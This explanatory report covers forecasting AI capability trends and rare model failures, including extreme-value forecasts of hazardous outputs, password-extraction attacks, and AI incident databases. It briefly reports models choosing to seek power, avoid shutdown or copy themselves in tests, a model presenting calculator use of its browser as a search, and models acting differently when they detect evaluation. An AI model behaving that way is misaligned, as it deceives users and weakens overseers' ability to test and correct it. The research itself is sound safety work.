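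A faster trend is more plausible now than it was in July, though it is still wise to give the old slope some weight. The two forecasts differ by 14 points after a year, so the 2027 records should soon show which is right.

### Time horizons and their intervals

METR's time horizon is a second measure of the trend. Kinniment and colleagues report that it is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an earlier update, had found the same growth rate, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing. The November estimate shows no sign of that slowdown.

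Individual time horizons are far less certain than the trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the version in use in March had only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. The resulting intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, which is equivalent to 3.6 months of progress at the current pace.

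The intervals widen further near the top of the range. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current trend, time horizons would take 13 months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end, so a jump equal to a few months of progress could easily be measurement error.

Opus 4.6 also shows how much the size of a jump depends on the assumed trend. Its estimated horizon was 719 minutes, up from 293 for Opus 4.5 ten weeks earlier, a gain of 1.3 doublings. That put it a little over two months ahead of schedule if horizons double every 3.6 months, but almost seven months ahead if they double every seven months, as METR had estimated in March 2025.

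A change of tasks can also hide a trend. If February's 12-hour horizon had kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would have passed 70 hours by November instead of reaching 27. Harder tasks could account for the whole difference, so anyone who joined the two figures would see a slowdown that may not have happened.

The trend also describes a limited kind of work. METR's update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new tests for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

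### The objection that capability has no scale

All these comparisons assume that capability is measured on what statisticians call an interval scale, where a step of a given size means the same thing everywhere. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale because each degree represents the same amount of warming. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability is one. School test scores aren't either. Someone who answers six questions out of ten is probably better at maths than someone who answers four, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better.

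The ECI has equal steps only because Epoch AI assumes a particular S-shaped curve between capability and score. Under that curve, going from 50% to 88% on a benchmark takes almost the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 98%. If the curve were a straight line, the first step would be nearly four times as large as the second. Lewis points out that a straight line with limits at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data about as well, so the data cannot show which steps are equal. He grants that the choice would mostly change small gaps between models and would not alter the broad picture.

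Lewis has a more serious doubt about the 2024 break. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. In his rough analysis, scores on benchmarks from 2024 onwards rise about 1.5 times as steeply with capability as scores on older ones. If the newer benchmarks concentrate on what reasoning models do best, the index may have exaggerated the acceleration.

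METR's tasks may have a similar flaw, because the set combines very short software tasks with much longer ones. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. Raising its accuracy per step to 95% raises its completion rate to 36%. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like acceleration once the longer tasks dominate the score. METR's trend steepens at about the point where the short tasks run out.

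If Lewis is right, Epoch AI's three measures share a fault, so they do not confirm one another. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such join, shows no break, as his account would lead us to expect. But Epoch AI's explanation of the WeirdML result fits equally well, and Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive because a real acceleration could produce the same results.

A forecaster who only wants to predict the index can use the steeper slope whatever its cause, as long as the mix of benchmarks stays similar. The cause matters much more for predicting what models will be able to do outside the tests, where part of the acceleration might disappear.

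### The same jump on different scales

The choice of scale also determines the kind of tail. Suppose a quantity X follows a power law, so that the chance of X being at least x is x^(−α). The logarithm of X is at least y exactly when X is at least e^y, so

P(ln X ≥ y) = P(X ≥ e^y) = e^(−αy)

This is an exponential tail with a mean of 1/α. Taking logarithms changes xi from 1/α to zero, although the events and their probabilities stay the same.

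The table applies this to AI, assuming that record gains on the ECI are exponentially distributed with a mean of 2.5 points, close to the average since 2024. It uses Epoch AI's rate of 5 points per doubling of the time horizon. The third column starts from a horizon of 27 hours.

| Gain on the ECI | Time horizon multiplied by | Hours added | Chance of a gain at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
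| 5 points | 2 | 27 | 14% |
| 10 points | 4 | 81 | 1.8% |
| 15 points | 8 | 189 | 1 in 400 |
| 20 points | 16 | 405 | 1 in 3,000 |

Each further 5 points on the ECI divides the chance by 7.4, so the tail is exponential in points. Each doubling of the multiplier also divides the chance by 7.4, so the tail is a power law in the multiplier, with an alpha of about 2.9 and a xi of 0.35. The 20-point gain is four times the 5-point gain on the ECI, but 15 times as large when measured in hours.

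The tail has a third shape when capability is measured as a percentage score. Near the top of the puzzle test ARC-AGI, a model's remaining errors fall by about a fifth with each extra ECI point. On this scale, the same distribution of gains has an upper limit at 100% and a xi of about −0.5. A forecaster could therefore correctly describe the next record as having a bounded, exponential or power-law tail, depending on which of the three scales they used.

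An analyst who converts a jump into years must still choose a scale on which to draw the trend, and the result depends on that choice. Opus 4.6 was two months ahead of a trend in which time horizon, in hours, grows exponentially. Lewis observes that its gain over Opus 4.5 in minutes, 426, was larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5. On a linear trend with the average yearly gain in minutes since 2019, that step would be almost ten years ahead, close to AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity. Few forecasters would fit a straight line to such data, but they would reject it because of the shape of the past curve, not because they know what a minute of time horizon is worth.

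### What survives

Stretching the scale does not change the order of the models, so the results about the timing of records still hold. How long a record stands does not change either, and it can give a rough idea of the size of the jump that set the record. On Epoch AI's scores, GPT-4's record stood for 352 days and o1's for 104.

Relying on order has its own weakness, because companies decide when to release models. Lewis imagines a company that has a far stronger model in reserve. Releasing it in one step would set one record after a long wait, while releasing a hundred small upgrades on the way would make the same progress look like a burst of records. Epoch AI partly guarded against this in its study of acceleration by also interpolating between records day by day, which did not change the main conclusions.

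The probability of a specific event also does not change with the scale. In the table, a 20-point gain and a sixteenfold increase in time horizon have the same probability because they are the same event. Forecasters can therefore agree on the probability that a model will pass a named threshold even if they disagree about how large a step that would be. But they still have to fit the tail on some scale, and separate fits in points and in hours may give different probabilities for events outside the range of the data.

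Several readers defended the existing measures. On LessWrong, where Lewis also posted his essay, one replied that the ECI and METR's time horizons have a correlation of 0.85, which suggests that both capture something real. Lewis agreed that models tend to improve across the board, but a high correlation is much stronger evidence for the ordering of models than for the size of the gaps between them. Rough comparisons of gaps may still be valid. Later in the essay, Lewis accepts that people can often tell a large gap from a small one without a proper unit, just as they can see that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is.

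Some scales also have a practical meaning, even if none measures capability itself. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so the ability to do tasks twice as long could plausibly be worth about twice as much. So far, task length and economic value have been only loosely linked. According to Lewis, time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to, with many caveats, a 20% gain.

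*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking particular milestones, actual use and what people will pay for. These measures arrive later and are harder to collect than benchmark scores, but a jump in them is easier to interpret. Lewis likewise considers money the least bad measure. To judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, for example, he would look at incidents, insurance premiums and counts of software flaws. One reader of his essay liked revenue as a measure but noted that, if the current trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

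## Experiments that forecast rare model behaviour from small tests

Capability forecasters have only a few dozen records and a disputed scale. Researchers who study how often a model misbehaves have better data. They choose the queries, know how many they sent and can send more, and they measure a probability, which has a clear meaning. They can also draw their test queries from the same source as the later queries on which they want to forecast the model's behaviour. These conditions are close to what extreme value theory requires, so its forecasts should have a better chance of working here than elsewhere in AI.

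These experiments aim to predict failures too rare to appear before a model's release. A company might test a model on 1,000 queries, while users send popular models billions a day. Suppose one query in 100,000 makes the model give out dangerous information. A random test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the problem, but ten million user queries would include about 100 that trigger it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in use.

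### A probability for every query

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that nearly always gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. The elicitation probability is the chance that one given query makes a model show a specified behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, base their forecasts on it because it shows how close each test query came to a failure, even if every answer in the test was harmless. Their method has five steps:

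1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Probabilities stop at 1, but the score has no upper limit.
3. Rank the scores and estimate the survival probability S of each one, which is the share of all possible queries that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 1/100 for the tenth highest.
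4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries, and convert that score back to a probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

p(n) = exp(−e^(−ψ(n)))

A straight line in step 4 means the scores have an exponential tail (xi = 0). This is an assumption, because the limit theorems also allow the other two kinds of tail. Jones and colleagues justify it by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. Searching through more queries for the most effective one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern.

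Suppose the line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries gives an elicitation probability of one in a billion at S = 1/100 and one in a million at S = 1/1,000. The scores are −3.03 and −2.63, so a is about −5.68 and b is about −21.82. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51, so the forecast score is −(11.51 − 21.82)/(−5.68), or −1.81, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 460.

| Number of queries | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability |
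|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.03 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 million | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

Each tenfold increase in queries moves the logarithm of the worst query's failure probability a third closer to zero, so the probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million and then to one in ten thousand. A test in which the worst query had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure can therefore lead to a forecast of a serious problem at scale.

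The forecast is also very uncertain, because ten scores determine the slope of the line only to within about a third. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the 95% range for 100,000 queries runs from roughly 1 in 470,000 to 1 in 18, so noise alone can easily make the forecast wrong by a factor of ten.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether four Claude models would reveal hazardous chemical or biological information. Two had safety training, and the other two were their base models. For each of 19 topics, another model wrote up to 100,000 queries. The researchers repeatedly drew a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries and a separate deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000. They then compared the forecast from the test set with the highest probability that any single query in the deployment set would elicit the information. To save computation, they mostly calculated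 the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence containing the information.

The baseline was a lognormal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine the forecast for extreme ones. The table gives each method's mean error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Lognormal |
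|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, hazardous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence in n queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest elicitation probability, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For the highest elicitation probability of hazardous information, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The mean error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, because some forecasts missed by much more. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Larger tests improved accuracy, with 86% of forecasts falling within a factor of ten for 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000.

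An underestimate is the more dangerous error because it could persuade a company to release an unsafe model. The straight line underestimated the true value 34% of the time and the lognormal 72%. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so the straight line tends to overestimate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains how such a bias can arise. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but the average rarity of such a score, taken on a logarithmic scale, is 1 in 1,800. The fitted scores therefore rise too quickly with the number of queries.

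The second row of the table is the share of queries that routinely produce a behaviour, meaning that their elicitation probability is above a threshold between 10% and 90%. Jones and colleagues forecast this share only when fewer than one query per test set, on average, crossed the threshold. The straight-line forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 and the lognormal forecasts by about 4,500. A moderate error in the tail becomes an enormous one because the analyst has to work out how many queries it takes to reach a given threshold.

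The third row is aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues' term for the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when each query is answered once. It can be high even if no single query has a high elicitation probability, because many small chances add up.

The last two rows come from a different experiment. Companies fit a model to a job, such as medical assistant, with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The tiny errors for the highest probability include test sets in which some system prompts already led the model to choose the misaligned option. In test sets where none did, the errors were 0.19 for the straight line and 0.28 for the lognormal. Jones and colleagues caution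 that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained the key piece of hazardous information. The mean error was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest elicitation probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment. Part of this accuracy comes from the narrow range of the data, because a few hundred answers per query are too few to measure a probability of one in a million.

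None of these deployments was more than about 1,000 times the size of the test, apart from some aggregate-risk forecasts that reused the same queries. As Jones and colleagues argue, reaching billions of queries means extrapolating only slightly further on a logarithmic chart, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far out.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, and the probability of one particular sentence is a crude substitute, because a model can express the same information in many ways. Sampling answers measures these probabilities more faithfully but takes a lot of computation. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely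 answer to each request, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

The researchers used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They made an unsafe version of each model through activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activity in a direction that weakens refusals. This version gives harmful answers far more often, so they weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals and a second model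 to judge which answers are harmful.

Angell and colleagues also tried to predict the risk from unseen queries. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, which gave 7,725 queries, and randomly assigned 30% to a test set and 70% to a deployment set. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

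1 − F(τ)^n

The same calculation gives the chance of at least one 100-year flood in a century. Angell and colleagues present their prediction as an application of extreme value theory, but use the observed distribution directly and fit no tail. The formula therefore assigns zero chance to any probability higher than the highest in the test.

Their predictions closely match the deployment set in a chart, but they report no numerical forecast error. The forecast was also easy, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and, with 25 versions of each request split at random, almost every request in the deployment set also had a version in the test set. The experiment supports their estimates of elicitation probabilities much more than it supports extrapolation.

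Another way to avoid extrapolation is to approach the rare event in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to prompts that make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. Each stage keeps the prompts that produced the most extreme answers, generates variations on them and raises the threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of four stages, the final behaviour has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 model answers and no access to the model's internals.

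Eshra and colleagues generate the prompts from random numbers, using the vocabulary of a separate language model. Changing that model changes the estimated probability, and they say that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) recommends direct estimates for the precise probability of a particular rare event, and the approach of Jones and colleagues for anticipating when failures will emerge at scale.

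### A kind of query that the test missed

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the straight-line method on messages from real users. They took 85,601 messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and calculated the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They used 44 messages to forecast the highest probability in larger sets. The forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models. The true value was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast at the size where each model's forecast was least accurate.

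Choosing the worst test size overstates the usual error, and 44 messages is less than half the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used. But the test and deployment messages came from the same pool, so a change in users cannot explain the failure.

The straight line can fail if the tail curves or if the test misses a rare kind of query with very high scores. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately created the second problem in an experiment where users try to make a model reveal a password. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a random test of 44 prompts has only a 13% chance of containing one, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance. If the test contains none, the line describes only ordinary attempts, but the optimised attacks determine the worst case in deployment.

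If a model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common queries can predict the rare scores, even with a better curve. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model so that the highest scores in large sets fell closer to the line fitted to small ones. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training cut it about threefold, after an earlier attempt had produced models that replied mostly with asterisks. Training against a risk score could also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking with measurements not used in training.

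A fixed safety margin would not help either, because the same method gave forecasts that were too high on average for several other quantities, including the length of replies.

### Changes in users, uses and models

The examples so far draw test and deployment queries from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kinds of query, and their simulated attackers do not adapt, whereas real attackers learn from failed attempts. In the numerical example, the best of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-460 chance of success, so an attacker who finds it and sends it 1,000 times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) covers forecasts that extrapolate over repeated attempts at the same task instead of over new queries.

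Attackers can also reword a request. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. In a sample of 100 requests, 11% produced a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B within 100 attempts. This rose to 61% with the most effective of 25 rewordings. A query that was one in a million in the test can become common once an attacker shares a successful prompt.

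Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes, if the deployment is large enough. When they drew the test queries from only the mildest family of password attacks and the deployment queries from the others, the forecast's squared error more than quadrupled.

The best evidence on ordinary users and updated models comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. They measured how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour appeared in the new replies and compared these rates with those seen after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For the latest, GPT-5.4, they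 fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast from its simulations was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for the model using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. This occurred 35 times per 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast rate. Assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall, since many rates barely changed. But the simulation was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

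Williams and colleagues also separated the causes of error. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its predecessor's users and then on conversations from its own, in the same simulated environment. The rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most, so ordinary use changed little between the two releases. The larger errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as the software that generated the replies. Older conversations also gave larger errors, averaging a factor of 2.4 for WildChat data from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent data.

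These results are reassuring about common behaviours, but OpenAI reports that the method cannot measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Forecasters have to extrapolate below that rate. Nobody has yet compared a tail forecast with a real deployment of billions of queries. A new product could also change how people use a model far more than GPT-5.4 did.

Models can also violate the assumption if they behave differently when they detect a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, but at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional evaluations. Elicitation probabilities measured on obviously artificial queries may therefore be misleading, even if researchers use many queries.

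Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. The forecaster could then refit the line as new kinds of query arrive and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. This would catch gradual changes but might detect a sudden one too late.

### How often, but not how much harm

All these methods forecast how often a behaviour occurs, not how much harm it could cause. A hazardous answer counts the same whether the user is a curious student who does nothing with it or someone with a laboratory who plans to use it. The 19 topics in Jones and colleagues' study also count equally, although some of the information could hurt one careless person and some could help to kill thousands.

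A tenfold rise in the number of harmful answers therefore does not necessarily cause ten times the harm. If a few users cause most of the harm, the total depends mainly on whether those users get an answer and what other obstacles they face. An elicitation probability measures neither. Forecasting severity requires data on actual harm, such as reports in incident databases.

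## What AI incident databases can and cannot show

Most public data on actual harm from AI comes from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Together they list thousands of entries, but fitting a tail requires amounts of harm, such as deaths or dollars, and these collections mainly contain news reports and ratings.

### How each collection chooses its entries

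The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, mostly news articles, and that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. Most contributors submit an article when they happen to come across one. Human editors then decide whether the event it describes qualifies as an incident, and group reports of the same event under one number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026, ending with Incident 1618.

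The OECD uses software to find AI incidents in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events that mention AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to harm, which may be injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

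On 2 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, up from about 17,048 in mid-September. That is about 32 new entries a day, roughly 20 times the rate at which the AI Incident Database grew over the summer. The entries vary widely. Those dated 1 December include a fake photograph of two Korean actors on a date and a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values. In one test, OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, and the monitor's software labelled this an incident although nobody was harmed.

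The MIT tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database and now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Because the tracker collects no incidents of its own, a trend in one source can't be used to confirm the same trend in the other.

Reported incidents are rising in both the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and reports that the OECD's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026. But the OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend measures danger; the share, for instance, falls whenever journalists write more about AI in general.

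### Severity ratings from a language model

A language model rates each incident in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* separately for ten types of harm, such as physical harm, property damage and financial loss. The severity scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and is ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

Two experts independently rated ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their agreement on severity, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was only 0.31, which statisticians conventionally call "fair". This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. That is a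 weak test, and the comparison probably favours the models, because a consensus reached after discussion should be less noisy than one person's first opinion.

Rating errors matter most at the top of the scale, where a tail fit gets its data. In a June 2026 export of the tracker's data, 10 of 1,498 incidents are rated 5 for direct financial harm. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one in 300 incidents that deserved a lower rating, about half of those ten would be mistakes.

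Ratings also hide the size of the worst events. The third entry in the AI Incident Database concerns the 2018 crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The tracker rates it 4 for direct physical harm, and an analyst can't recover the death toll from that rating. In an older, vaguer set of labels in the AI Incident Database, the "severe" level includes cases in which a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so a near miss and several deaths can share a label.

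Ratings could support a rough tail fit if each level had fixed numerical limits. Suppose 100 incidents cost at least $1 million and ten of them cost at least $100 million. Incidents would then be ten times rarer at a hundred times the loss, which implies an alpha of 0.5. The tracker's scale includes some quantifiable criteria, but its top level has no upper limit.

### How the ratings cluster

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the June export without treating the ratings as quantities. A Lorenz curve plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20% and so on. The Gini index reduces the curve to one number, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has nearly all of it. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once.

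A Lorenz curve of deaths would help show how heavy the tail is. If deaths followed a power law with an alpha of 1.5, the worst 1% of incidents would cause 22% of all deaths, compared with 66% if alpha were 1.1.

Giudici and colleagues had no such amounts, so they counted how many incidents of each type of harm had each rating from 1 to 5. They counted direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description separately, then calculated an index of how unevenly the incidents were spread over the five ratings. The index does not assume that a 4 is twice a 2, but it also ignores the order of the ratings. A type of harm therefore gets a high value if its incidents cluster at one rating, whether that rating is "catastrophic" or "negligible".

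Environmental harm had the highest index, at 0.461, and malicious content had the lowest, at 0.359. The index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, and environmental harm comes close to that because nearly all of its ratings are "negligible". Only one incident has a direct environmental rating above 1, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

Giudici and colleagues suggest that the types with the highest values may deserve closer examination, but warn that a high value does not by itself mean severe harm. In these data, high values mostly indicate less severe harm. They also calculated a simpler score that, unlike these values, takes the order of the ratings into account. For direct harm, it ranks malicious content first and environmental harm last.

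### Forecasting the number of reports

The number of incidents is easier to forecast than their severity. At a 2025 forecasting hackathon, one team predicted that the yearly number of reported incidents would be 6 to 11 times its current level by 2030. The team fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to the yearly totals in the AI Incident Database. They allowed the slope to change in 2021 and gave more weight to recent years. They used a second model to divide each total among seven kinds of risk, such as misinformation and malicious use, and calculated 90% intervals by simulation.

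The team's median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 44% a year. This is close to the 48% yearly growth from 2022 to 2024, so the forecast mainly continues the recent trend. The headline multiple is too high, however, because the team divided its 2030 interval of about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents by 215, the 2024 total in its own table. Measured from the 302 incidents forecast for 2025, the increase is about 4 to 8 times.

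To test the model, the team forecast three past years using only earlier data.

| Year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |

The average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a baseline that scaled up the average of the previous three years. All three totals fell within the 90% intervals, but the team had used the same three years to choose the intervals' width. All three forecasts were too low, and so was the forecast of 302 for 2025. Stanford HAI counts 362 incidents for that year, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the database had grown in the meantime.

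Late entries complicate any such forecast. Atherton explains that the 109 incidents added from February to April 2026 include many older ones, partly because he had been searching news from Southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed. Nine of the first 25 incidents in that batch happened before 2026.

Nowcasting corrects for these delays by estimating how many recent events are still missing. If 60% of a year's incidents usually enter the database by the end of that year, a count of 300 in December implies an eventual total of about 500. The hackathon team proposed this as a next step, using the weekly copies of the database that go back to 2021. The method assumes that delays follow the same pattern as before, so a new search for incidents in neglected countries would make its estimates less reliable. It also can't account for incidents that nobody ever reports.

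### Separating harm from use

Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous or people were using it more. Mengesha and colleagues use an approach from epidemiology to separate the two. They define a precise question, estimate harm and exposure for two periods, and compare how fast each has grown.

Mengesha and colleagues' worked example concerns US conversations in which users seek help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harm is a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that rate to American users of all chatbots and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI's figures also implied that about 60% of ChatGPT's replies in such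 conversations were undesirable until July 2025, and about 8% by the end of the year.

The resulting estimates are about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a rise of about two-thirds, while the rate of harm per conversation fell from 60% to 33%. After rough allowances for error, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that use grew while harm per use fell, a 10% probability that both grew, and 32% to cases too close to call. All of these figures depend on assuming that other companies' chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers, behave like ChatGPT.

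The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful cases in them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase comes from two entries that each cover many cases instead of a single event. One is based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters. A tail fitted to those 12 entries would be extremely heavy, entirely because of how editors group reports.

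### What blocks a tail fit

Nobody seems to have published a tail fit to the deaths or financial losses from AI incidents. An analyst could recover many of the death counts by reading the original news reports, but other problems would remain.

News coverage favours large events, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose an incident's chance of entering a database doubles with every tenfold rise in deaths. The chance is then proportional to x^0.3, where x is the number of deaths. If the true density falls as x^(−(α+1)), the density of recorded incidents falls as

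x^(−(α+1)) · x^0.3 = x^(−(α − 0.3 + 1))

The recorded tail exponent is therefore 0.3 too low. A true alpha of 1.5 would be estimated as 1.2, and the estimated chance of an event 1,000 times the threshold would be about eight times too high. More data would not help, because new incidents would be reported just as selectively. The bias ends only at sizes where every incident is reported, which start at about 2,000 times the threshold if a tenth of the incidents at the threshold enter the database.

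Other large harms may never enter a database, because someone must notice the harm, recognise AI's part in it, and record and report it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. It could affect far more people than a robotaxi crash and still never make the news. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They point out that the databases define an incident as a single event, which leaves out most harm that builds up over months or years.

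New laws are unlikely to fill these gaps soon. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but does not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of developers and the most serious events, and it does not require public disclosure either.

Some datasets include harm that the incident reports don't establish. When Li and colleagues could not tell whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot convinced someone to euthanise a dog, they treated the decision as a mistake. This is a reasonable way to sort harms into types, but it would inflate the largest values in a tail fit.

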